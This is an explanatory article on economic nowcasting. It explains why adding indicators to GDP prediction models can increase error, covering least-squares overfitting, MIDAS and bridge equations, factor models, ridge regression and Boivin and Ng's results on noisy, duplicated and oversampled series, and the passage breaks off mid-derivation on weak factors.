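# Factor models and sparse selection in nowcasting: when more high-frequency data makes predictions worse

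## What a nowcast is and what each extra indicator costs

A nowcast is an estimate of a statistic for the current period, or one that has just ended, made before the official figure comes out. The word is a contraction of "now" and "forecasting". Meteorologists used the term long before Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small introduced it into economics in 2008, as Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno recount in *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World* (2023).

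The statistic is usually the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the broadest measure of an economy and one of the slowest to be published. The first official figure comes about four weeks after the quarter ends in the United States and Britain, six weeks in Japan and eight in Canada. In the meantime, central banks have to set interest rates using partial evidence, such as monthly figures for jobs, retail sales and housing starts, surveys of businesses, and weekly or daily financial series. Researchers call the slow statistic the target, each series that might help to predict it an indicator (or predictor), and the whole collection the panel, which has N series over T periods.

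For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow model forecasts 13 components of US GDP and adds them up, with no adjustment by hand. Its first nowcast for the third quarter of 2026 came on 30 July, a month into the quarter. By 3 September, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) page showed growth of 4.7% at an annual rate. The last nowcast, on 28 October, was 3.3%, according to EconoTimes's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026). The next day, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, published its first, "advance" estimate of 3.4%, as its *GDP Price Index* (2026) page records.

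GDPNow aims to predict the BEA's advance estimate, which it missed by a tenth of a point. It missed the second estimate by a full point. That estimate, published on 25 November, was 4.3%, as Brown reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The BEA had also put the previous quarter's growth at 1.5% twice before raising it to 2.2%. Anyone who compares nowcasting models therefore has to decide which estimate to treat as the truth.

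The indicators also end at different dates, which econometricians call the "ragged edge" of the panel. On 3 September a forecaster already had the August survey of manufacturers, which had come out two days earlier. Retail sales data ended in July, because the August figure was not due until 16 September, and GDP data ended in June. Some series also begin late, because nobody collected them before. The edge changes with every release, and the nowcast sometimes changes with it. In the Atlanta Fed's (2026) table of updates, GDPNow's figure for the fourth quarter of 2026 fell from 2.9% on 25 November to 1.9% two days later, after a single batch of early trade and inventory data. Most of that fall came from net exports. The nowcast was back at 3.1% on 1 December, then fell to 1.8% on 4 December after the jobs report.

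### Why extra information cannot hurt an ideal forecaster

Forecasters can now collect hundreds of indicators, but they often find that adding more makes a nowcast less accurate. This is puzzling because they could leave out any series that does not help.

The puzzle is sharper when put formally. Write y for the target, x for the indicators in hand and z for some additional ones. E[y|x] is the conditional expectation, the average value of y among all the cases in which the indicators take the value x. Bruce Hansen's textbook chapter *Conditional Expectation and Projection* proves that this average is the best possible predictor of y from x, in the sense that no other formula has a smaller expected squared error. It also proves that

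E[(y − E[y|x,z])²] ≤ E[(y − E[y|x])²].

A forecaster who sees both x and z can ignore z and use E[y|x], so the best predictor based on both is at least as good as E[y|x]. This holds for any joint distribution with finite variance, however noisy or irrelevant z is.

Hence the harm must come from somewhere else, and the same chapter shows where. Let m stand for the true conditional expectation and g for whatever formula the forecaster actually uses. Then

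E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − m)²] + E[(m − g)²].

Adding indicators can shrink the first term but never increase it. The second term is the error from having to estimate m from a limited number of past quarters. An additional indicator makes a nowcast worse when it increases the second term by more than it reduces the first.

### The price of a coefficient

For the simplest method of estimation we know exactly how large the penalty is. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that make the squared errors in the sample as small as possible. Suppose that k indicators follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, that the target is a linear function of them plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², and that the forecaster has T past quarters. The expected squared error on a new quarter is then

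σ²(1 + k/(T − k − 1)).

The result goes back to *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (Breiman and Freedman, 1983), and *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives a short proof. In both papers, σ² includes the variance that the omitted indicators would have explained.

The error on the new quarter comes from that quarter's noise, with variance σ², and from the errors in the estimated coefficients, multiplied by the new quarter's indicator values. If X is the table of past indicator values and x the new row, the variance of this second part is σ²x′(X′X)⁻¹x, and over Gaussian data x′(X′X)⁻¹x averages k/(T − k − 1). Here k is the number of estimated coefficients, and T − k − 1 is roughly how many more past quarters there are than coefficients. Correlation among the indicators does not change this average, because least squares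 gives the same predictions when the indicators are replaced by an equal number of linearly independent combinations of them. An intercept adds about as much error variance as one more indicator.

Adding one indicator reduces the denominator of the formula σ²(T − 1)/(T − k − 1) by one, so the new indicator helps only if it cuts the residual variance by a fraction larger than 1/(T − k − 1). The following figures assume 80 quarters, or twenty years, of data.

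| Indicators in the regression (k) | Expected squared error on a new quarter, above σ² | Average squared error inside the sample, as a share of σ² | Cut in residual variance that the next indicator must bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 94% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 34% | 75% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 103% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 60 | 316% | 25% | 5.3% |
| 70 | 778% | 13% | 11.1% |

A cut of 1.4% is a low threshold, corresponding to a correlation of about 0.12 between the new indicator and the part of GDP growth that the first five leave unexplained. But economic indicators move together, so a twenty-first series on manufacturing mostly repeats the other twenty. As k grows, the threshold rises and the typical indicator contributes less.

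The third column shows why forecasters do not notice the damage at once. With 40 indicators, the average squared error in the sample is half the noise variance σ², but the expected squared error on a new quarter is double σ². Least squares has used the spare coefficients to fit chance patterns in those 80 quarters that will not recur. In-sample fit cannot reveal this overfitting, because adding a variable never worsens the fit.

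The remedy is an out-of-sample test, in which the forecaster estimates the model on one stretch of history and scores it on quarters not used in the estimation. The usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Taking the root returns the figure to percentage points, so a 103% rise in mean squared error is a 42% rise in RMSE. Squaring also gives large errors more weight. By the Atlanta Fed's count, the final GDPNow nowcasts for 2011 to mid-2025 have an average absolute error of 0.77 points but an RMSE of 1.17, which suggests that a few quarters had very large errors.

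Out-of-sample tests in this field cover few quarters. In *Parameter Proliferation in Nowcasting*, Cashin, Han and colleagues (2025) had 166 candidate variables for predicting Chinese GDP growth. They estimated their models on 51 quarters of data from 2007 to 2019 and compared them on the 13 quarters from the start of 2020 to the start of 2023. With so few test quarters, most of them in the pandemic, one or two errors could decide how the models rank.

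The formula assumes that quarters are independent draws from a stable relationship, but recessions last for several quarters, relationships drift, and 2020 was unlike anything before it. Each extra coefficient therefore probably adds more error than the formula implies. The expected error is infinite when k is within one of T, but it falls again as k rises further, provided that the forecaster chooses the smallest set of coefficients, by overall size, among the many that fit the sample perfectly. Belkin and colleagues prove that if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, and the forecaster has no idea which variables matter, using all of them can beat using any number smaller than T. The signal in their example is 25 times as large as the noise, which is far cleaner than any GDP data. When the forecaster does know which variables matter most, the best number is again below T, and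 Breiman and Freedman found it to be a small fraction of the number of data points.

### What weekly data do to the count

So far each indicator has added one coefficient. But a quarter has 13 weeks, and if every week gets its own coefficient, 30 weekly indicators need 390. Over twenty years a weekly series has more than a thousand observations, but the regression has only 80 to fit, because the target is observed once per quarter. With 390 coefficients and 80 quarters, least squares has infinitely many perfect fits.

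The oldest economy is the bridge equation. The forecaster averages or sums each indicator over the quarter and regresses the target on the result:

y = α + βx + error,

where x is now a quarterly figure. To deal with the ragged edge, a small auxiliary model first forecasts the months or weeks that are still missing. Lawrence Klein pioneered many of these methods, central banks have long relied on them, and GDPNow uses them for components of GDP. Thirty weekly indicators now cost 30 coefficients, which by the formula still puts the expected squared error 61% above σ². The averaging has a price of its own: the first week of the quarter counts for as much as the last. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues add that the forecaster needs a different equation for each pattern of missing data, and cannot tell how much of a change in the nowcast is due to the surprise in a given release.

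MIDAS regression (for mixed-data sampling) keeps the weekly figures but makes their weights follow a smooth curve. For one indicator, with x₁ the latest week and x₁₃ the earliest,

y = β₀ + β₁(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃) + error.

Among the curves that Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov (2006), in *MIDAS Regressions*, studied, the most familiar is the exponential Almon:

wⱼ = exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²) / Σᵢ exp(θ₁i + θ₂i²), with i running from 1 to 13.

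The division makes the weights add up to one. If θ₁ and θ₂ are both zero, every week has a weight of 1/13, which gives the simple average used in the bridge equation. With θ₁ = −0.2 and θ₂ = 0, the latest week has a weight of about 20% and the earliest about 2%. A non-zero θ₂ allows the weights to rise and then fall. We estimate both θs from the data, so each indicator adds three parameters to estimate (the slope β₁ and the two θs) instead of 13.

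For one or two indicators this works well, but three parameters for each of 30 indicators make 90, and there are still only 80 quarters. Other versions have the same problem. Beyhum and Striaukas (2024), in *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting*, build each set of weights from four fixed polynomial curves. This keeps the regression linear and easier to estimate, but it still needs four coefficients per indicator. Unrestricted MIDAS gives every lag its own coefficient, which Cashin and colleagues consider reasonable where frequencies are close, as with three months to a quarter. Bridge equations and weight curves reduce the number of coefficients per indicator, but none of these methods reduces the number of indicators.

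### Sparse and dense models

Reducing the number of indicators requires an assumption about how the useful information is spread among them. A sparse model assumes that only a few indicators have nonzero coefficients, which the forecaster must find. A dense model assumes that most indicators matter a little, so the forecaster pools them without estimating a separate coefficient for each. Either model will be wrong about the economy to some degree, but it can still predict better than the unrestricted regression if its assumption introduces less error than the estimation error it removes.

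Forecasters have taken three approaches. Some condense the whole panel into a few common factors, unobserved variables that move many indicators at once, and predict the target from those. Dynamic factor models, the standard tool at central banks, work this way. Others select a few indicators and discard the rest, often with the lasso, a regression that penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Others use the target to guide the condensing, for instance by keeping only the indicators that help predict GDP growth and extracting factors from those.

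## The case for condensing every indicator into a few factors

In a recession, factory output, hiring, retail sales and business surveys tend to fall together. Supporters of factor models take this as evidence that a few common forces drive most economic series. On this view, each series helps measure those forces, so adding a new one should improve the estimate of them or at worst leave it unchanged.

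The factor model puts this as

X = ΛF + e.

X holds the indicators, F the values of r common factors, and Λ the loadings, which record how strongly each indicator responds to each factor. The idiosyncratic errors e contain everything else. A strike at one carmaker, for instance, moves car production but barely touches the rest of the panel. The number of factors is small, usually between one and five, however large N is. The forecaster estimates the factors and then runs what economists call a diffusion-index regression,

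y = α + β′F̂ + error,

where F̂ stands for the estimated factors in the quarter. The regression leaves out the idiosyncratic errors, so it rests on an assumption that Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, spell out: GDP does not depend on movements peculiar to single indicators.

With two factors and 80 quarters of data, the least-squares formula gives an expected squared error only 2.6% above σ², whether the panel has 20 series or 200. Here σ² includes whatever the factors fail to explain. Each factor also has N loadings to estimate, but each indicator's loadings come from its own monthly history, not from the 80 quarters of GDP. Giannone and colleagues had about 200 US series starting in January 1982, with more than 270 months of data on each.

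### Principal components

The forecaster observes neither F nor Λ and has to estimate both from X, usually by principal components. The forecaster first converts each series to growth rates or changes, to remove any trend, and rescales it to mean zero and variance one. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the N series that varies most over time, among sums whose squared weights add up to one. The second has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The weights are the eigenvectors of the panel's covariance matrix, so they don't depend on GDP, and the variance of component i is the matching eigenvalue, dᵢ. The forecaster keeps the first few components as F̂ and drops the rest.

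A simple case shows why size helps. Suppose there is one factor with variance 1, every indicator has a loading of 1, and the idiosyncratic errors are independent with variance σ². The average of the N indicators in month t is then

x̄ₜ = Fₜ + (e₁ₜ + e₂ₜ + … + e_Nₜ)/N.

Averaging the indicators leaves the factor unchanged but shrinks the errors. The sum of N independent errors has variance Nσ², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. If σ² is 4, a single indicator is mostly noise, but an average of 25 has an error variance of 0.16 and an average of 100 has 0.04. The errors must be independent, or nearly so, because errors that move together don't cancel.

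Any two indicators in this example have a correlation of only 0.2. With 100 of them, each rescaled to variance one, the covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 20.8 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.8. The first component accounts for about 21% of the panel's variation and each of the others for less than 1%. This gap reveals the factor. A weak factor, which affects only a few series or has only slight effects, produces no such gap, and principal components may miss it.

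### Ridge regression

A forecaster who uses principal components has to decide how many to keep. Ridge regression, the other common dense method, doesn't require that decision. It gives every indicator a coefficient and minimizes the sum of squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty pulls all the coefficients toward zero without setting any of them exactly to zero. A Bayesian would get the same estimates by giving each coefficient a normal prior centered on zero.

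The two methods look different but are close relatives, as de Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, explain. Write f̂ᵢ for the latest value of component i and α̂ᵢ for its least-squares coefficient. Every one of these forecasts then has the form

w₁α̂₁f̂₁ + w₂α̂₂f̂₂ + …

Ordinary least squares sets every weight w to 1. Regression on principal components sets w to 1 for the components it keeps and to 0 for the rest. Ridge regression sets wᵢ = dᵢ/(dᵢ + c), where c is the penalty divided by the number of observations, so it shrinks the small components instead of dropping them, as a factor forecast does. With c = 5 and the eigenvalues from the example above, the first component gets a weight of 0.81 and each of the others 0.14.

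De Mol and colleagues tried ridge, lasso and principal components on the large US panel that earlier factor studies had used. The forecasts were highly correlated and about equally accurate for a wide range of penalties. They also proved that the ridge forecast approaches the best possible linear forecast as the panel and the sample grow, provided that the penalty grows with the number of indicators and most indicators are informative about the target. A panel with a factor structure meets the last condition, but one padded with irrelevant series may not.

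The lasso's good score is consistent with the factor view, because a few well-chosen series can stand in for the factors in a panel this collinear. But de Mol and colleagues expect the choice of series to shift with minor changes in the data, so they see little economic meaning in the particular series the lasso selects.

### Factors that evolve over time

Principal components need a complete table. At the ragged edge this means throwing away the newest surveys until slower series such as industrial production catch up. The method also treats each month in isolation, although booms and slumps last. The dynamic factor model deals with both problems by adding a state equation, which describes how the factors evolve:

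Fₜ = AFₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

A measures how much of last month's state carries over, and uₜ is the new shock. The forecaster estimates Fₜ with the Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a prediction with noisy measurements. With one factor, and one indicator x whose loading is 1, each month takes three steps:

1. Predict the factor as A times last month's estimate. Call the variance of this prediction's error P.
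2. Compute the weight K = P/(P + R), where R is the variance of the indicator's idiosyncratic error.
3. Move the estimate by K times the surprise, meaning the gap between x and its predicted value. The variance that remains is (1 − K)P.

Giannone and colleagues estimated such a model in two stages. They first cut the panel off at the last month for which every series had a figure and extracted principal components from this complete block. They then estimated Λ and A by least squares, treating the components as the true factors. In the second stage, they ran the Kalman filter, and a backward pass called the smoother, over the whole ragged panel. They set R to infinity for any figure not yet published, which makes K zero. An indicator therefore affects the estimate from the day it comes out, and in a month with no data the estimate is the state equation's prediction.

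Later models include GDP in the factor model itself. According to Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, Bańbura and Modugno in 2014 adapted the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the factors and re-estimating the loadings, so that series with gaps or late starts can contribute to both. GDP enters as a monthly series with a figure only every third month. Its quarterly growth is approximately a weighted sum of five monthly growth rates, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The quarter's first month gets the largest weight because growth in that month raises output in all three months of the quarter.

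A single system predicts every series in the panel as well as GDP. When new data arrive, the change in the nowcast is therefore

revision = Σ weight × (published figure − predicted figure).

Forecasters call the gap in brackets the news. A terrible jobs report doesn't change the nowcast if the model had already predicted it. The weight depends on how closely the series follows the factors and on what other data are already out. In the US panel of Giannone and colleagues, the block of releases that included the Philadelphia Fed's survey of manufacturers reduced uncertainty the most, because it was the first block with data on the current month. Central banks value this breakdown of revisions by release because they have to explain why a nowcast moved.

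### Why a noisy series should do no harm

The argument that a large panel is safe depends mainly on the weight K. Suppose the estimate of the factor has an error variance of 1 before this month's data arrive. An indicator with a noise variance of 4 gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. One with a noise variance of 25 gets 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04, so even an extreme reading hardly moves the estimate. With several indicators whose noise is independent, each one's weight is 1/R, where R is its noise variance, divided by the sum of 1 and all the 1/R terms. The remaining variance is 1 divided by the same sum.

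| Indicators available | Weight on each | Remaining variance of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| One with noise variance 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| One with noise variance 25 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Both of these | 0.19 and 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 24 with noise variance 4 | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| 129 with noise variance 4 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

Adding the bad indicator to the good one still lowers the remaining variance slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78. A series unrelated to the factor has a loading of zero and gets no weight. The ideal forecaster's guarantee holds here too, again because the calculation treats the loadings and noise variances as known. A real forecaster has to estimate them, so a useless series usually gets a small accidental weight.

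Schiavoni, Palm and colleagues (2020), in *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data in state space*, tested a factor model in simulations. The target was an unobserved trend, such as underlying unemployment, that a survey measures late and with noise. They added 100 timely series that shared one factor, and varied the correlation between that factor and the shocks to the trend's slope. For each setting, they simulated 500 histories of 150 periods.

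When the factor was unrelated to the target, adding the 100 series raised the squared error by 3% to 5%. The researchers count this as no deterioration, though it is a small loss. With a correlation of 0.99, adding the series reduced the squared error by 18% to 28% for the trend's level and by 70% to 80% for its slope. The break-even point for the level was a correlation of around 0.5. Setting half of the loadings to zero, so that 50 of the series were pure noise, changed little.

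The penalty stayed small because a single parameter connected all 100 series to the target. But the simulated series obeyed the model's assumptions, including independent errors. In real Google search data, the factor from all 162 usable series had no significant link to unemployment. Schiavoni and colleagues did better with 39 series chosen for their relation to unemployment.

### Tests on economic data

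The best-known comparison is Stock and Watson's *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (2012), which tests whether a forecaster who keeps five principal components loses anything useful. Stock and Watson used 143 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2008 and computed the components from the 109 that were not totals of others. They forecast each series for 1985 to 2008, always estimating on the latest 100 quarters. They compared the five-component forecast with methods that could use 50 components: plain least squares and four shrinkage methods, which reduce a component's coefficient when the evidence for it is weak. Pretesting drops every component whose t-statistic falls below a threshold, bagging averages such choices over resampled data, and Bayesian model averaging and a logit curve reduce the coefficients smoothly. The table gives each method's RMSE relative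 to the five-component forecast, at the median of the 143 series.

| Method | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five components | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Least squares on 50 components | 1.110 | 1.087 | 1.066 |
| Pretesting | 1.048 | 1.030 | 1.048 |
| Bagging | 1.022 | 1.011 | 1.016 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.014 | 1.009 | 1.014 |
| Logit shrinkage | 1.027 | 1.019 | 1.022 |
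| Autoregression (the series' own last four values) | 1.007 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

At the median, none of the methods that could use the other 45 components beat the forecast from the first five alone. For the components of GDP, one quarter ahead, the shrinkage methods were 3% to 8% worse. Their errors were 3% to 8% smaller than the factor forecast's for inventories, and they did slightly better for housing. Stock and Watson concluded that for most series, including the main measures of real activity, forecasting with a few factors makes efficient use of the panel.

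The last row shows that an autoregression, which ignores the panel, was nearly as good as the factor forecast one quarter ahead and better at longer horizons. The test years were unusually calm, and economists have found that most series became harder to predict in them. When Stock and Watson used cross-validation to cover the whole period from 1960, the factor forecast beat the autoregression for more than three-quarters of the series one quarter ahead, compared with about half in the later years. All these forecasts predict future quarters from quarterly data, so they don't measure the advantage of timely monthly releases. They also don't test the effect of panel size, because every method drew on the same 109 series.

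In *DFROG*, van Dijk, van Rooijen and de Winter (2024) tested how the number of series affects the accuracy of the model of the same name, the Dutch central bank's dynamic factor model of GDP growth. They used panels of 24, 67 and 129 monthly series. The smallest contained only headline indicators, and the larger ones added increasing sectoral detail. They estimated thousands of variants, scored them on the quarters from mid-2013 to the third quarter of 2023, and used a regression to separate the effect of each design choice on the squared errors. Going from 24 series to 129 raised the squared error by 3%, and the panel of 67 did about as well as the smallest. Including business and consumer surveys lowered the error by 21%.

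Making the panel five times larger did little harm to accuracy, whereas a regression with 129 coefficients would have failed. It also brought none of the gains implied by the σ²/N argument. This may be because 24 fairly good indicators already remove 86% of the uncertainty about the factor, as in the table of weights, so another 105 can remove at most the remaining 14%. No number of indicators reduces the part of GDP growth that the factors do not explain. The bank chose the panel of 67, mainly because it helps policymakers to interpret individual releases.

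### Factor models at central banks

Giannone and colleagues tested their model on the 40 quarters from 1995 to 2004, using two factors and the data available early in the second month of each quarter. Its mean squared error was 91% of the error from a constant-growth forecast. The equivalent figure was 94% for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' predictions at about the same time. Neither beat the constant-growth forecast for the following quarter. A three-point lead over 40 quarters is weak evidence that the model was better, especially since it used revised data that the economists had not seen. But a mechanical method using 200 series had roughly matched professional judgment, and in 2023 Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues wrote that almost every central bank had a nowcasting model.

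The Dutch record is more mixed. Before the pandemic, the average nowcasts of professional analysts had an RMSE 3% to 25% larger than DFROG's, depending on the month of the quarter. Over the whole period, including 2020, the analysts' RMSE was 10% to 33% smaller. Van Dijk and colleagues attribute this to information missing from the monthly indicators, such as news of a lockdown before it shows up in the statistics. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues take a more favorable view of how factor models did in 2020. By mid-April, their models for seven advanced economies pointed to a contraction close to double digits, based almost entirely on surveys. The paper compares those nowcasts with the eventual GDP figures but not with rival forecasts.

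The rule that revisions are proportional to surprises caused trouble in 2020. The New York Fed stopped publishing its factor model in September 2021 and relaunched it in 2023 with time-varying volatility, an allowance for outliers and a factor active only from March to September 2020. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what the new version would have predicted. Even with these changes, the job losses of April 2020 would have moved the nowcast for that quarter from about −16% to −143% at an annual rate. The nowcast would have ended near −36%, against a first official estimate of −32.9%.

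The new version was slightly more accurate than the old one in calmer times. Its final nowcasts for 2006 to 2019 had a mean squared error of 1.3 against the advance GDP estimate, compared with 1.5 for the old version. For the ten quarters from the end of 2020 to early 2023, its mean squared error was 7.7, an RMSE of about 2.8 percentage points.

Large panels have become less popular even among supporters of factor models. The New York Fed's model has 35 series, compared with the roughly 200 used in 2008 by Giannone, who helped build its first version. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues note that, in theory, forecasters can add as many variables as they like, because the estimates improve as the panel grows. In practice, they advise adding a series only if it carries a signal and doesn't nearly duplicate one already in the panel.

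## How extra series can spoil the factors

Boivin and Ng (2003), in *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?*, explained the reasoning behind this advice. Statistical agencies design a sample to represent a population, but the panel in a factor model is whatever the researcher has collected, mostly from a few broad categories such as industrial production, prices and interest rates. If the researcher starts with the best series in each category and keeps adding more, the later series will follow the common factors less closely, and more of them will resemble series already in the panel. Categories that agencies publish in fine detail will also take up a growing share of the panel. Boivin and Ng showed that the resulting noise, duplication and oversampling can each make the factor estimates worse.

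### Noise

Suppose that each of 20 series equals the factor plus an independent error with variance 1. Their average estimates the factor with an error variance of 1/20, or 0.05. Now add 20 series with an error variance of 4. The plain average of all 40 has an error variance of

(20 × 1 + 20 × 4)/40² = 0.0625,

so doubling the panel has made the estimate worse. In general, adding n noisier series to N₁ series with error variance 1 worsens the plain average if the new series have an error variance above 2 + n/N₁, which is 3 in this case.

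The equal weights cause the problem. Weighting each series by the inverse of its error variance gives an error variance of 1/(20 × 1 + 20 × ¼) = 0.04, lower than the 0.05 from the good series alone.

Principal components come close to this ideal. Rescaling every series to variance 1 shrinks the noisier ones, and the first component then gives them smaller weights because they are less correlated with the rest. If the factor has variance 1 and we know the covariance matrix exactly, the error variance in this example is 0.042. Noisy series with independent errors therefore do little harm if the weights are accurate. But in a large panel, the small accidental weights on useless series add up.

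Boivin and Ng simulated 12,150 designs, 1,000 times each. They combined 20 to 60 clean series with up to 15 noisy ones and up to 60 whose errors were correlated with those of the clean series. They measured accuracy as the share of the variation in the true factors that the estimated factors reproduced, and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, accuracy peaks at about 11 noisy series and by about 22 has fallen back to its level with none, although Boivin and Ng concluded that noisy series start to reduce accuracy at around 22. That figure is also an extrapolation, since no design had more than 15. Each additional series with correlated errors lowered accuracy by about half a point on a scale of 100, starting with the first.

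### Duplication

If ten series have independent errors with variance 1, their average has an error variance of 0.10. Including every series twice adds no information and leaves the average unchanged, so its error variance is still 0.10. But a method that assumes all 20 errors are independent would calculate an error variance of 1/20, or 0.05, which is half the true value.

Copying every series equally does no damage beyond this false precision, but copying them unevenly makes the factor estimate less accurate. If the forecaster instead adds ten copies of one series, the plain average has an error variance of (11² + 9)/20², or about 0.33. The first principal component has an even higher error variance, 0.45. It is the combination with the largest variance, so it gives more weight to the eleven identical series and picks up their shared error.

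Real panels contain near-copies of the same series. Boivin and Ng examined 147 monthly US series, a standard panel from earlier factor studies. After they removed six common factors, the errors of 115 series still had a correlation above 0.5 with the error of at least one other series. The errors of two stock-price indexes had a correlation of 0.99. Duplication may also help explain why the Dutch central bank's model gained nothing from its largest panel, since most of the extra series were sectoral detail.

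Fresoli, Poncela and Ruiz (2024) measured the false precision in *Dealing with idiosyncratic cross-correlation when constructing confidence regions for PC factors*. They simulated panels in which neighboring series had error correlations of 0.7, fading with distance, and computed 95% confidence intervals for the factor as if the errors were independent. With 100 series and 100 periods, the intervals contained the true factor only 61% of the time, compared with 94% when the errors really were independent. Doubling the number of series raised coverage only to about 64%. Their correction, which accounts for the larger error correlations, raised coverage to 80% with 100 series and 100 periods, and reached 90% with 200 series and 500 periods. They also note that ignoring the correlations can make the intervals too wide, depending on the loadings and on whether the errors reinforce or offset each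 other.

### Oversampling

Principal components rank a panel's factors by how much variation they explain, so the ranking depends on which series the researcher collected. Boivin and Ng illustrated this with two independent factors, which we can think of as a real factor that drives output and jobs and a nominal factor that drives prices. They simulated 20 series with a loading of 0.8 on the real factor and 20 with a loading of 0.6 on the nominal factor, all with variance 1. The real factor's eigenvalue is 20 × 0.64 + 0.36, or 13.2, and the nominal factor's is 20 × 0.36 + 0.64, or 7.8. The first component therefore follows the real factor, whether or not that factor helps predict the target. With 40 nominal series, the nominal eigenvalue would be 15.0 and the order would reverse.

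In one simulation, the target depended only on the nominal factor. The forecast error was scaled so that 0 matches the forecast from the true factor and 1 is about as bad as ignoring the factors. With one component from the 20 nominal series, the error was 0.28. Adding the 20 real series but keeping one component raised it to 1.07. Adding a second component lowered it to 0.30.

Keeping more components therefore fixes the oversampling problem, but each one adds a coefficient to the forecasting regression, and the forecaster has to know how many to keep. Boivin and Ng warn that the usual criteria for choosing this number can mislead, because they count the factors that matter for the panel rather than for the target.

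In the same simulations, adding more series to the 40 informative ones improved the estimated factors only slightly. Two components from those 40 series reproduced 94.4% of the variation in the true factors. Adding 60 series that responded only weakly to the factors raised this to 95.5%, and adding another 40 series of pure noise barely changed it.

### Forecasts from smaller panels

Boivin and Ng then tested smaller or reweighted panels of the 147 US series. They predicted growth over the next twelve months in four real variables (industrial production, income, sales and employment) and inflation in four price indexes, for 1971 to 1997. The forecasts combined factors with the target's own past values. Some panels left out series whose errors were strongly correlated with those of others. Others kept all 147 but gave less weight either to noisy series or to series with correlated errors.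 Boivin and Ng estimated these errors by first removing either six or three factors from the data. The table gives the average forecast error relative to an autoregression, so a figure below 1 means the factors helped.

| Series used for the factors | Real variables, six factors removed | Real variables, three removed | Prices, six removed | Prices, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 147, unweighted | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
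| 71, after pruning | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 33, after further pruning | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 33, chosen again at each date | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| All 147, noisy series weighted less | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| All 147, correlated errors weighted less | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 46 nominal series | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 60 real series | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

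The case for pruning by error correlation is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The panel of 33 series forecast real variables better than the full panel of 147 when the researchers removed six factors first, but much worse when they removed three. They also gave the smaller panel an unfair advantage by choosing its series using data from the whole period, including the years they were forecasting. When they chose again at each date using only the data then available, the 33 series did about as well as all 147 for real variables and somewhat worse for prices. Even so, a forecaster could discard more than three-quarters of the panel with little loss of accuracy.

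Factors from the 46 nominal series (interest rates, exchange rates, money and prices) predicted real variables better than factors from the whole panel. For employment, the relative error was 0.65 with the nominal factors and 0.92 with the whole-panel factors. Factors from the 60 real series added nothing, presumably because the equation already included the target's own past values. The nominal factors were useful but ranked low in a panel dominated by real series, which is the oversampling problem. When predicting prices, the pattern reversed, and the nominal factors did worse than no factors.

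Alvarez, Camacho and Pérez-Quirós (2012), in *Finite sample performance of small versus large scale dynamic factor models*, instead sorted 146 of the same series into 13 categories, such as orders, housing and stock prices, and kept the one series in each that was most correlated with the others. They then compared a dynamic factor model of these 13 series with one of all 146.

For industrial production, the two models had equal errors one month and twelve months ahead, but the large model did better at six months, with a relative error of 0.66 against 0.73. For employment, the large model was more accurate one month ahead (0.84 against 0.91), and the small one was slightly better at the longer horizons. The small model was more accurate for both consumer and producer prices at all three horizons. One month ahead, the large model's errors for producer prices were 14% larger than the autoregression's,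 while the small model's were no larger than the autoregression's. In these comparisons, the number of factors was chosen from the data. With a single factor, the large model was more accurate one month ahead for all four targets. The evidence for using 13 series instead of 146 is therefore weakest at the horizon closest to a nowcast.

### Weak factors

Standard principal components theory assumes that factors are pervasive, meaning that all but a negligible number of the series respond appreciably to them. In *Selecting the Relevant Variables for Factor Estimation in a Factor-Augmented VAR Model*, Chao and Swanson (2022) think a real panel is more likely to mix relevant and irrelevant series.

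Let λ be the sum of a factor's squared loadings over all the series. With several factors, λ is the sum for the weakest one. If the factor is pervasive, λ grows in proportion to the number of series, N. Adding an irrelevant series raises N by one but leaves λ unchanged.

This matters because irrelevant series produce eigenvalues of their own. Take N unrelated series with variance 1. Every eigenvalue of their true covariance matrix is 1, but in a sample of T months the largest is about (1 + √(N/T))², since some combinations of so many series move together by chance. With 1,500 series and 240 months it is about 12. When N is much larger than T, the chance eigenvalue is of the order of N/T, and a factor is sure to stand out only if λ is much larger than that. This leads to the condition

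N/(Tλ) → 0

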